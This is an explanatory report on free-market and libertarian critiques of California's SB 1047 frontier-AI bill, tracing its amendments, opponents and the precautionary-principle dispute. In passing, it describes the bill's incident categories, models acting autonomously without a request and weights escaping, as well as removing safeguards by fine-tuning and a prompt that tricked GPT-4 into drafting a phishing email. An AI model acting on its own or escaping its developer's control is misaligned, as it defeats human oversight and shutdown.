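# Libertarian and free-market critiques of California's SB 1047

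## What did SB 1047 require, and how did it reach the governor?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote it to reduce the chance that AI would help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Market-oriented think tanks, venture capital investors and many open-source developers had campaigned against it, arguing that it would slow innovation and make developers of general-purpose tools responsible for what other people did with them. Supporters thought the duties modest and pointed out that the leading companies already claimed to do much of what the bill required.

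The two sides were often describing different versions of the bill. Legislators amended it ten times, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a dated list on a legislative tracking site, shows twelve versions between 7 February and 3 September 2024. Only the last version, the enrolled text, could have become law.

### Models, compute, weights and fine-tuning

SB 1047 dealt with frontier models, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, describes as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Such a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the model enormous quantities of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The total arithmetic this takes is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or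 FLOP. The bill's main threshold was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prepared for a hearing that June, put this at roughly ten times the compute used to train any model then in existence. Compute is a crude stand-in for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

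A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Legislators mostly called such models "open source." The committee staff saw a tradeoff in publishing weights, since outside experts can inspect an open model in ways they cannot inspect a closed one, but people who want to produce deepfake pornography or propaganda can also modify it more easily. Publication is also hard to undo, because the copies sit on machines the developer does not control.

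Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, and it costs far less than the original training. The committee staff compared the amounts of data involved. OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4's original training used about 65 million times as many, or 13 trillion, according to leaked specifications that the staff warned might not be entirely reliable. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can therefore change how it behaves, and can try to remove its safeguards, for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about who should be responsible for the altered copy.

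### What the enrolled text covered

The enrolled text, published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer would reasonably assess that cost using average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

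The bill used a separate term, "covered model derivative," for copies of covered models. The term included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, and copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but stayed within the compute threshold. Read literally, neither the definition of a covered model nor that of a derivative includes a copy whose only change was a fine-tune costing less than $10 million, whether or not the drafters intended this.

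The bill's duties all depended on its definition of "critical harm", which set a high threshold. The definition covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that resulted in mass casualties. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, and its conduct would have been a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if committed by a person. The definition also included other grave harms to public safety "of comparable severity".

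The bill excluded a harm from the list if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, if the model did not materially contribute to the other software that did the damage, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable the harm. Ordinary fraud or defamation carried out with a chatbot fell well outside this definition.

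### What a developer had to do

The first set of duties applied before training began. A developer had to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, taking account of attackers with the skill and resources of a state. It also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model or its derivatives under the developer's control. Before doing so, it had to consider, as appropriate, whether switching a model off might disrupt critical infrastructure.

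Most of the paperwork lay in the written safety and security protocol. This document had to specify protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law, roughly the precautions that a careful person would take in the same position, and Californians already owe something like it to one another: the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version, began its account of existing law on injuries with the state's civil-code rule on want of ordinary care. The protocol also had to set out:

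- a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, with an explanation of how the tests dealt with later modification by others and with the possibility that someone might use the model to build another covered model;
- the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down;
- the procedure for changing the protocol itself;
- requirements objective enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them.

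Senior staff had to be responsible for ensuring compliance with the protocol, and the developer had to review it every year. The developer had to publish a copy and send the same copy to the state Attorney General, with only the redactions reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could request the full version, which would be exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law. The developer also had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risk. The bill did not list these measures, and the scope of this duty is harder to determine than that of the other pre-training duties.

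The next set of requirements applied once the model existed. Before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, or making it available commercially or publicly, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. The bill's one outright prohibition barred a developer from using a model beyond those exempt purposes, or releasing it, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. No agency had to approve a release. The developer judged the risk itself, and the Attorney General could contest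 that judgement in court.

This prohibition applied to models that a company kept in-house. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that an earlier version of the bill did not mention private or not-for-profit use, and that its effect on companies with in-house models was therefore unclear. The enrolled bill removed this uncertainty by covering any use not exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

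After release, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026, publish a redacted audit report and give the Attorney General the full one on request. The state agency responsible for binding audit rules had until 1 January 2027 to write them, so the first audits might well have taken place without them. Each year, and within 30 days of first use or release, the developer also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to include an assessment of how the protocol might prove insufficient.

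Developers had a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents: 72 hours after learning of the incident or of facts that gave reasonable grounds to believe one had occurred. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways: a model acted autonomously without a user's request, its weights were stolen or escaped, its controls failed critically, or someone used it without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

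In carrying out their duties under the bill, developers would have had to "consider" industry best practice and guidance from federal and state bodies. The blogger thezvi noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that the state's guidance would not have been mandatory. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the guidance and the regulations before they took effect. The Attorney General could have enforced the law by suing for injunctions, damages and civil penalties. Where a developer's duties strictly conflicted with a federal government contract, the contract would have prevailed.

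### Employees, computing clusters and CalCompute

The enrolled bill's whistleblower protections drew less criticism than its rules on testing models. A developer could not stop employees from taking information to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. The same protection applied if an employee had reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered by the bill and even if the employer had broken no law. The term "employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing such risks. Each developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, update the complainant monthly on the investigation, and share the complaints every quarter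 with directors and officers who were not implicated in them. The February version protected only disclosures to the Attorney General about breaches of the safety duties.

The bill also imposed duties, similar to banks' know-your-customer rules, on operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, purpose and means of payment, log the IP addresses used for each access, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to keep its records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. It also had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was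 using to train or run models.

The last component was a subsidy, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster called CalCompute that was meant to widen access to computing power. A 14-member consortium would have designed the cluster, which the drafters wanted to place within the University of California if possible. The consortium would have had until 1 January 2026 to report to the legislature on the cluster's design, cost and funding. The section would have operated only after the legislature appropriated money for it in a budget.

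### From outline to the governor's desk

Wiener published an outline of his proposal in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it, and SB 1047's were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations had stated their opposition by the first committee hearing in April.

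In the Senate, the judiciary committee approved the bill 9–0 on 2 April, the governmental organization committee 11–0 on 23 April, and the appropriations committee 5–0 on 16 May. The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, a count that LegiScan's *Votes* confirms. By then the bill had been amended five times, on 20 March, 8, 16 and 30 April, and 16 May.

The bill was amended five more times in the Assembly, on 5 and 20 June, 3 July, and 19 and 22 August. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that Wiener made some of these changes after the Senate vote to address industry groups' concerns. The votes against the bill still grew. The Assembly's privacy committee passed it 8–0 on 18 June, the judiciary committee 9–1 on 2 July and the appropriations committee 11–3 on 15 August. On 28 August the full Assembly passed it 48–16, with 15 members not voting.

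The Assembly had amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote again. It accepted the changes on 29 August by 30 votes to 9, according to the official action history reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Senate opposition had grown from one vote to nine over the summer, even though the amendments had mostly made the bill less strict. Public attention had grown too. In June, the Assembly privacy committee's staff were already writing of "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception".

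The legislature presented the bill to Newsom on 9 September. He had until 30 September to sign or veto it (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*), and he vetoed it on 29 September.

### Four versions of one bill

Four of the twelve prints account for most of the public argument.

| Version | Stage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Introduced in the Senate | Starting point: covers models above 10^26 operations or of similar performance, with no cost floor; exempts a model from most duties if its developer certifies a "positive safety determination"; creates a Frontier Model Division |
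| 16 May 2024 | Passed by the Senate on 21 May | Renames the determination a "limited duty exemption" and makes seeking it optional |
| 3 July 2024 | Before the Assembly appropriations committee | Adds the $100 million cost floor; drops the exemption; asks for "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk |
| 3 September 2024 (enrolled) | Sent to the governor | Replaces "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care"; drops the Frontier Model Division and keeps a nine-member board |

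The exemption has the most complicated history of these provisions. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required every developer of a covered model to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that could, and certified so under penalty of perjury, was exempt from most of the other duties, including adopting the protocol and the shutdown capability.

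The 16 April redline of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) changed "shall determine" to "may determine" and gave the exemption its new name. The definition in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that the demanding test of excluding the possibility was still there when the Senate voted in May. An undated redline on the tracking site LegiPlex softens the test to "provide reasonable assurance". This must be the 5 June print, the only one between the Senate vote and the hearing at which the Assembly's privacy committee proposed to abolish the exemption.

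Abolishing the exemption removed the clause that critics could most easily present as a demand to prove a negative. It also made the developer of a covered model subject to every duty, however harmless the model looked. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that this raised costs without improving safety.

The cost floor did more for smaller companies. Before it was added, the bill could cover a model that performed about as well as a 2024 model trained on 10^26 operations, even if it had taken much less computing and money to train. By July, a covered model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs (Orrick, 2024). Critics who warned in April that falling prices would eventually bring start-ups under the bill had read it correctly, but by August they needed a different argument for that warning.

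Not every amendment eased the burden. Third-party audits would have begun in 2028 under the June version, but the enrolled text moved them up to 2026. The February and June versions also required developers who sold access to covered models, and operators of computing clusters, to publish uniform price schedules. Free-market readers had particular reason to dislike this provision, which was dropped from the enrolled text without much notice.

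Supporters' assurances also need to be checked against dates. In June the Assembly privacy committee's staff told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", since developers would need a shutdown capability only for models they controlled. The February wording had given reason to worry because it defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. By June the staff's summary applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model. The staff's reading was defensible, because a downloaded copy counted as a derivative, but it required an inference. The enrolled text applied the words to both derivatives and the covered model.

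## Who made the free-market case against the bill?

Most critics of SB 1047 argued that lawmakers should punish people who misuse AI and leave the development of models alone. Venture capital investors, open-source developers and analysts at free-market think tanks all made this argument during 2024, but they disagreed about how much regulation they could accept and whether amendments could fix the bill. Business associations and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it, partly for reasons that had little to do with free markets.

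### Think tanks and writers

Dean Ball wrote one of the earliest critiques in February 2024, the week Wiener introduced the bill. Ball was a state and local policy analyst, but he noted that he was not a lawyer and was not writing on behalf of Stanford's Hoover Institution. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he argued that the bill would apply the precautionary principle to AI by restricting models until developers had shown them to be safe enough, which he thought would effectively outlaw new open-source models. He acknowledged that his case assumed open-source AI was good for both innovation and safety. Ball did not object to Wiener in general and liked his pro-housing record.

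The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, found more to praise. In an essay written the week after the Senate vote in May, it called a bill limited to testing and reporting for the largest models and gravest risks "perfectly sensible". It also supported the whistleblower protections. It objected to the uniform price schedules for computing power, and suggested deleting the clause that extended the duties to models with "similar" performance and asking for safety certification before release instead of before training. Later amendments met all three objections, so the essay's criticisms apply much less to the enrolled text than to the May version. The foundation would still have preferred Congress to act.

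On 14 June, a group of think tanks sent the legislature a joint letter, according to ALEC Action (2024), an advocacy group that promotes free-market policy in state legislatures. Nine of the ten signatories represented organisations: the Abundance Institute, the International Center for Law & Economics, ALEC Action, the American Consumer Institute, the Center for Data Innovation, the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Digital First Project. The tenth was Vance Ginn, a former chief economist at the White House budget office.

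The International Center for Law & Economics published the text, which asked Wiener and his colleagues to make "substantial changes" or withdraw the bill. The signatories mentioned the $100 million cost floor, so they must have been reading the version printed on 5 June. Their objections covered the precautionary principle, compliance costs, the cost threshold and open-source software. They also warned that California would become an outlier, because a bipartisan group of US senators had recently set out a different approach.

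R Street signed again in August, with a more mixed coalition. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces a letter dated 27 August from eight organisations, including the technology-policy group TechFreedom, the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, and the start-up group Engine. They accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted several amendments in good faith, but they thought no amendment could fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They also complained that legislators had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. That is an odd complaint for a free-market group, since CalCompute was a public subsidy, and it suggests that the coalition shared an opposition to the bill more than a philosophy.

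*California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason as the Assembly prepared to vote, claimed that AI safety advocates had exploited a political vacuum, because mainstream academics and companies had little reason to lobby before the bill appeared. This may explain why start-up founders and professors were slow to react, but larger companies' trade groups had opposed the proposal since February, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported.

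### Investors

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, took the most categorical position of any prominent critic. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited interview the firm published on 19 June, general partner Anjney Midha (2024) was asked how he would regulate AI. He replied, "There should be zero liability at the model layer." He wanted lawmakers to pursue malicious users, prioritize security against attacks over broader AI safety, and speed up open-source development. He also urged Californians to call their Assembly members and ask for a no vote.

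The firm's lawyers were more conciliatory than Midha had been in his interview. On 2 August its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener a 14-page letter, which Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) summarised. In the letter, a16z (2024) made seven main objections, ranging from the bill's effect on start-ups to its treatment of open-source models. It also argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce and duplicated existing criminal law. But it wrote that people negotiating in good faith could resolve the legal problems, and it asked Wiener to reconsider particular provisions.

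Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed Airbnb and Dropbox, joined the opposition on 21 June with a letter signed by more than 140 founders of AI companies. It was the firm's first public statement on the bill, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024). Luther Lowe, its head of public policy, said the letter had come together among founders in less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech". The founders feared liability for other people's misuse of their software and claimed that developers could go to jail, which Wiener flatly denied. They addressed the letter to the chairs of the Assembly's privacy committee, which had approved the bill three days earlier, and its judiciary committee, which had not yet voted.

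The National Venture Capital Association represents hundreds of venture firms and the companies they fund. On 6 August, NVCA (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it shared the goal of safe AI but opposed the bill as written.

### Open-source developers

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI and created the fastai software for training models, was one of two critics from the open-source world who wrote on 29 April. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) compared an AI model to a word processor or a calculator, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody will use it for harm. He was open to strict rules on AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and wanted government agencies to have money to hire experts.

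Howard expanded the argument in a longer article on 17 June. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) recommended regulating systems, meaning finished products in use, rather than the models inside them. In a note added later, Howard said the Assembly's privacy committee had told him that the original definition of artificial intelligence was always meant for systems, and he now blamed the problem on a "critical definition error". Some of what critics of the bill took for deliberate policy may therefore have been drafting errors.

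Chris Lengerich, founder of a start-up group called Context Fund, was the other. His *Alternative to SB 1047* (2024) proposed forcing companies that deployed AI at a certain scale to make their products work together through open protocols. This would have been a substantial intervention in the market, aimed at monopolies. Bloomberg Law reported that he and others had talked to Wiener's office first, and decided to campaign publicly because they felt the changes on offer did not meet their concerns.

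The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched with more than 50 other organisations, published its objections in May. AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* recommended regulating high-risk applications instead of model development. If legislators insisted on their approach, it asked for three amendments:

- an exemption that responsible open-source developers could realistically obtain;
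- duties limited to situations the developer controlled;
- separate exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, made a similar distinction between technology and its applications. In his letter to readers, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he listed measures he would welcome, including a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for AI-generated content, and more investment in safety research. The letter is undated, but he criticised a five-person board, so he must have read a version earlier than the enrolled text.

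Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face were the open-source critics furthest from a libertarian position. In a joint letter of 8 August (Mozilla, 2024), they called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and praised CalCompute. They asked legislators to define "reasonable assurance" more precisely, require regular updates to the computing thresholds, and broaden the definition of open source. They also thought the bill needed changes to its basic structure.

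R Street's coalition had worried about the Frontier Model Division's discretion over the thresholds. The August amendments dropped the division, but the coalition pointed out that the Government Operations Agency had gained the power to revise the definition of a covered model.

### Opponents with other reasons

Business associations often objected to who was making the rules. On 8 May the California Chamber of Commerce led ten groups, including advertisers, manufacturers and land-title companies, in a letter that the software trade association SIIA (2024) published. They shared the start-ups' worries about liability and open source, but their main concern was consistency. They asked California to wait for guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and they preferred national and international standards to any that the Frontier Model Division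 might write. A libertarian might oppose the same duties just as strongly if they were federal, but these associations gave less reason to think that they would.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had a different objection. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported AI governance against demonstrable risks, along with CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Wiener answered complaints of this kind in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), saying that other bills then in the legislature dealt with discrimination and deepfakes,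 and that "you can't do everything in one bill".

Lofgren's letter also made several arguments similar to a16z's. She warned that developers would stop releasing open models and that companies might leave California. She disagreed with the free-market critics about what should replace the bill. ALEC Action wanted regulation only where it was "absolutely necessary", narrow and aimed at concrete harms, while Lofgren's list of neglected problems would justify a good deal of new law. Deepfakes were one of the few subjects on which Lofgren, ALEC Action and Ng all wanted the state to act.

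### How the campaign unfolded

The free-market groups organised late. Ball, Howard and Lengerich had published their criticisms before the Senate passed the bill on 21 May, but the think tanks' joint letter came more than three weeks after the vote. The day before the vote, Wiener (2024) reminded critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had published his outline eight months earlier, and assured them that more than three months remained for amendments. He held a town hall on 30 May. Bloomberg Law reported that he also offered changes for open-source developers, including language to protect them when others had substantially fine-tuned their models.

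Most of the investors' campaign followed within a few weeks. Chamber of Progress launched a petition in the same week as Midha's interview and Y Combinator's letter, and a16z then published an open letter. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* described a website that a16z also set up, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said that he appreciated their engagement but that they had misinformed founders and the public. He told Goldman a few days later that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

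In the first full week of August, NVCA, Lofgren, Mozilla's group and Engine sent legislators their letters about the 3 July version. On 15 August, the day the appropriations committee approved the bill, eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom with serious concerns. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly speaker that new amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but that they still saw substantial problems with it. R Street's coalition asked Newsom to veto the bill on 27 August, a day before the Assembly's final vote.

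By September amendments were no longer possible, and the remaining critics mostly stopped asking for them. On 12 September, NVCA (2024) asked for a veto. The AI Alliance (2024), which had proposed detailed amendments in May, said a veto would allow a more balanced approach. Mozilla was milder in its public update on 30 August, saying it hoped Newsom would consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source.

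The letters against the bill reflect fewer independent judgements than their number suggests. NVCA's August letter repeats a sentence from the think tanks' June letter almost word for word, warning that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". An appeal to Newsom headed *Open Letter* shares most of its central sentence with the letter a16z published in June. Opponents also cited one another. R Street's coalition quoted the eight House Democrats, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and her fellow Democrat Ro Khanna in its own request for a veto. Shared drafting is normal in lobbying, and people who sign a letter presumably agree with it, but it makes the letters weak evidence that many experts independently studied the bill and reached the same view.

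The September appeal had 228 signatories by mid-month, including partners at a16z, staff of the Abundance Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and academics such as Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Yann LeCun of New York University, who was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Some had little in common, judging by their comments to the governor. Anatoly Yakovenko, who runs the blockchain company Solana Labs, wanted AI companies to have an exemption like Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Zachary Kallenborn, an adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considered AI risks worth worrying about and wanted the state to assess them better before regulating. A software engineer at Walmart predicted that the panic over AI would look silly by 2028.

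## Did the bill apply the precautionary principle?

Critics with very different politics all charged that SB 1047 restricted AI models before anyone had shown that the models did harm. Ball made the charge in the bill's first week, and the think tanks put it first among the objections in their joint June letter. They called this approach the precautionary principle, which libertarian writers on technology contrast with a rule they call permissionless innovation. The charge is fairer under some versions of the principle than others, and much fairer against the bill's February text than the enrolled one.

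### Two rules for new technology

Adam Thierer, who signed the June letter for the R Street Institute, did much to popularise permissionless innovation. In his 2014 book of that name, he argued that the law should allow experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society should deal with problems if they appear. He thought that basing policy on hypothetical worst cases would prevent the best cases from happening. But he has accepted precaution against harms that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

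The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Its best-known official statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This fairly modest rule forbids no activity and does not assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, went further by putting that burden on whoever proposes the activity. Critics of SB 1047 usually had the Wingspread version in mind.

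In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Banning a new drug may protect some people from side effects but leave others to die of the disease, so a rule against creating any risk would forbid both the drug and the ban. In his view, the principle seems to recommend something only because people focus on one risk and overlook the others. He still thought some protection was justified against a potentially catastrophic risk to which nobody can assign a probability, provided that regulators considered the costs of that protection.

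Midha's argument resembled Sunstein's. He said that the country needed better AI for its defence, and that SB 1047 would slow the innovation that could produce it. If he was right, the bill would have reduced one danger while increasing another. Supporters could answer that the bill dealt with exactly the kind of catastrophe against which Sunstein accepted precaution.

### What the February text demanded before training

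Critics had in mind the February bill's "positive safety determination", a certification before training that the developer could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. The bill defined such a capability as the ability to enable one of its listed catastrophic harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model.

The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The test was demanding because a developer seeking certification had to consider what skilled people might turn its planned model into.

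The text made the determination easier for some models. A developer could make it if its model would score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a determination. This would have helped companies catching up with their rivals, but it would have been little use to a company training the world's most capable model, because there would be no stronger model to compare it with.

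A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but first had to put security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place, as the enrolled text also required, and follow all applicable guidance. The strictest requirement was to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. After training, the developer had to test the model and could then make the determination based on the results.

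Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that developers would have to apply the precautionary principle before training a model, not merely before distributing it, and he was right about the timing. He also reasonably asked how a company could rule out a capability in a model that did not yet exist. Developers can forecast a model's scores on broad benchmarks from the computing power they plan to use, but models often show particular abilities that nobody predicted.

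Ball's example was weaker. He had GPT-4 write a phishing email to the staff of a wastewater plant, using a prompt in broken English from someone claiming to be the plant's IT director. The model could not have detected the trick. But a competent criminal can write such an email or pay someone to do it, so an attack probably would not have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The bill also counted only cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The example shows that no developer could prevent every misuse of a language model, but the bill did not require that.

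The California Chamber of Commerce made a stronger version of the timing objection in a letter quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It argued that developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had made the determination, a "perpetual catch-22" that prevented them from training frontier models at all. The Chamber misread the bill, which set out the conditions for training without a determination. In the ordinary route described in *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a developer would train under safeguards, test for hazardous capabilities and claim its exemption if it found none.

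The staff nonetheless agreed that the pre-training assessment was confusing. They were right, since few developers could have used it honestly for a frontier model.

### "Guarantee", "prove" and "zero possibility"

The think tanks wrote in June that the limited duty exemption, as the determination was now called, would require developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. But the exemption had become optional two months earlier, in the 16 April print, so developers could train a model without making any determination. By then the bill also treated a good-faith mistake as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the other requirements were met.

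The 5 June print, the version the signatories had, also changed the test. A developer that wanted the exemption now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. A new definition said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which clearly rules out calling the standard a "guarantee".

Midha made the same mistake five days later, in an interview where he also discussed the June amendments. He said that developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used for the listed harms. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank, went further and claimed that the bill required assurance of "zero possibility" that a model had hazardous capabilities. No version of the bill required that. The February wording came closest, because a developer had to exclude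 the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or could come close to having one, but the word "reasonably" qualified this requirement from the start.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) counted these claims among the most significant false statements about the bill, and suggested that they probably helped get "reasonable assurance" removed from it. A narrower version of the critics' complaint still holds. An exemption that requires reasonable assurance about a model nobody has trained yet is hard to obtain, even though reasonable assurance falls well short of a guarantee, and a developer without the exemption has to follow all the other rules.

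The exemption lasted only a few more days. The staff proposed to abolish it at the 18 June hearing, and LegiScan lists an amended print dated 20 June. Brookings attributes the new shutdown wording, which the staff had proposed at the same time, to that print, so the exemption almost certainly disappeared on the same day. The bill no longer included this kind of certificate when Y Combinator's founders sent their letter on 21 June, or when a16z's lawyers and NVCA wrote in August. Critics who still said that developers had to certify a model's safety before training it were describing an earlier version of the bill.

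### What precaution survived

Removing the exemption made the bill more precautionary in one respect. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain compute threshold were "inherently risky", so it made little sense to exempt some of them altogether. But they acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", in which case the state could raise the threshold. Presuming risk from compute alone is a mild form of precaution, which the free-market critics could have emphasized more.

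The bar on training was dropped after the 5 June print. The staff's summary of their amendments does not list it among the duties before training, and the enrolled text does not contain it. At the same time, the bar on release became firmer. Under earlier prints, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The staff found in a dictionary that "refrain" could mean resisting a passing impulse, and worried that a developer might only have to try its best, so they replaced it with a flat prohibition.

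The enrolled text kept the prohibition and the main duties that applied before training. The author's August amendments, summarised in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, had changed the standard to reasonable care, so a developer could lawfully release a model with some risk of catastrophe if the developer's precautions were good enough.

Supporters sometimes understated what the bill required. thezvi wrote that under the new standard "No one ever has to ‘prove’ anything". That is true in the sense that matters most for the Wingspread version of the principle, because developers would not have needed permission, and the state would have had to show in court that a risk was unreasonable. But developers would still have had to keep test records, file compliance statements and undergo audits, so they would have had to provide evidence of their safety practices before anything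 had gone wrong.

Enforcement also became less precautionary over the summer. The enrolled text allowed the largest civil penalties only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings summarised the change as preventing the Attorney General from suing at all until a critical harm was imminent or had happened. This overstates the change, since the enrolled text listed injunctions separately, without that condition. The state could in principle have asked a court to stop a dangerous release in advance, but it would have had little financial leverage over a developer whose sloppy protocol had not yet hurt anyone.

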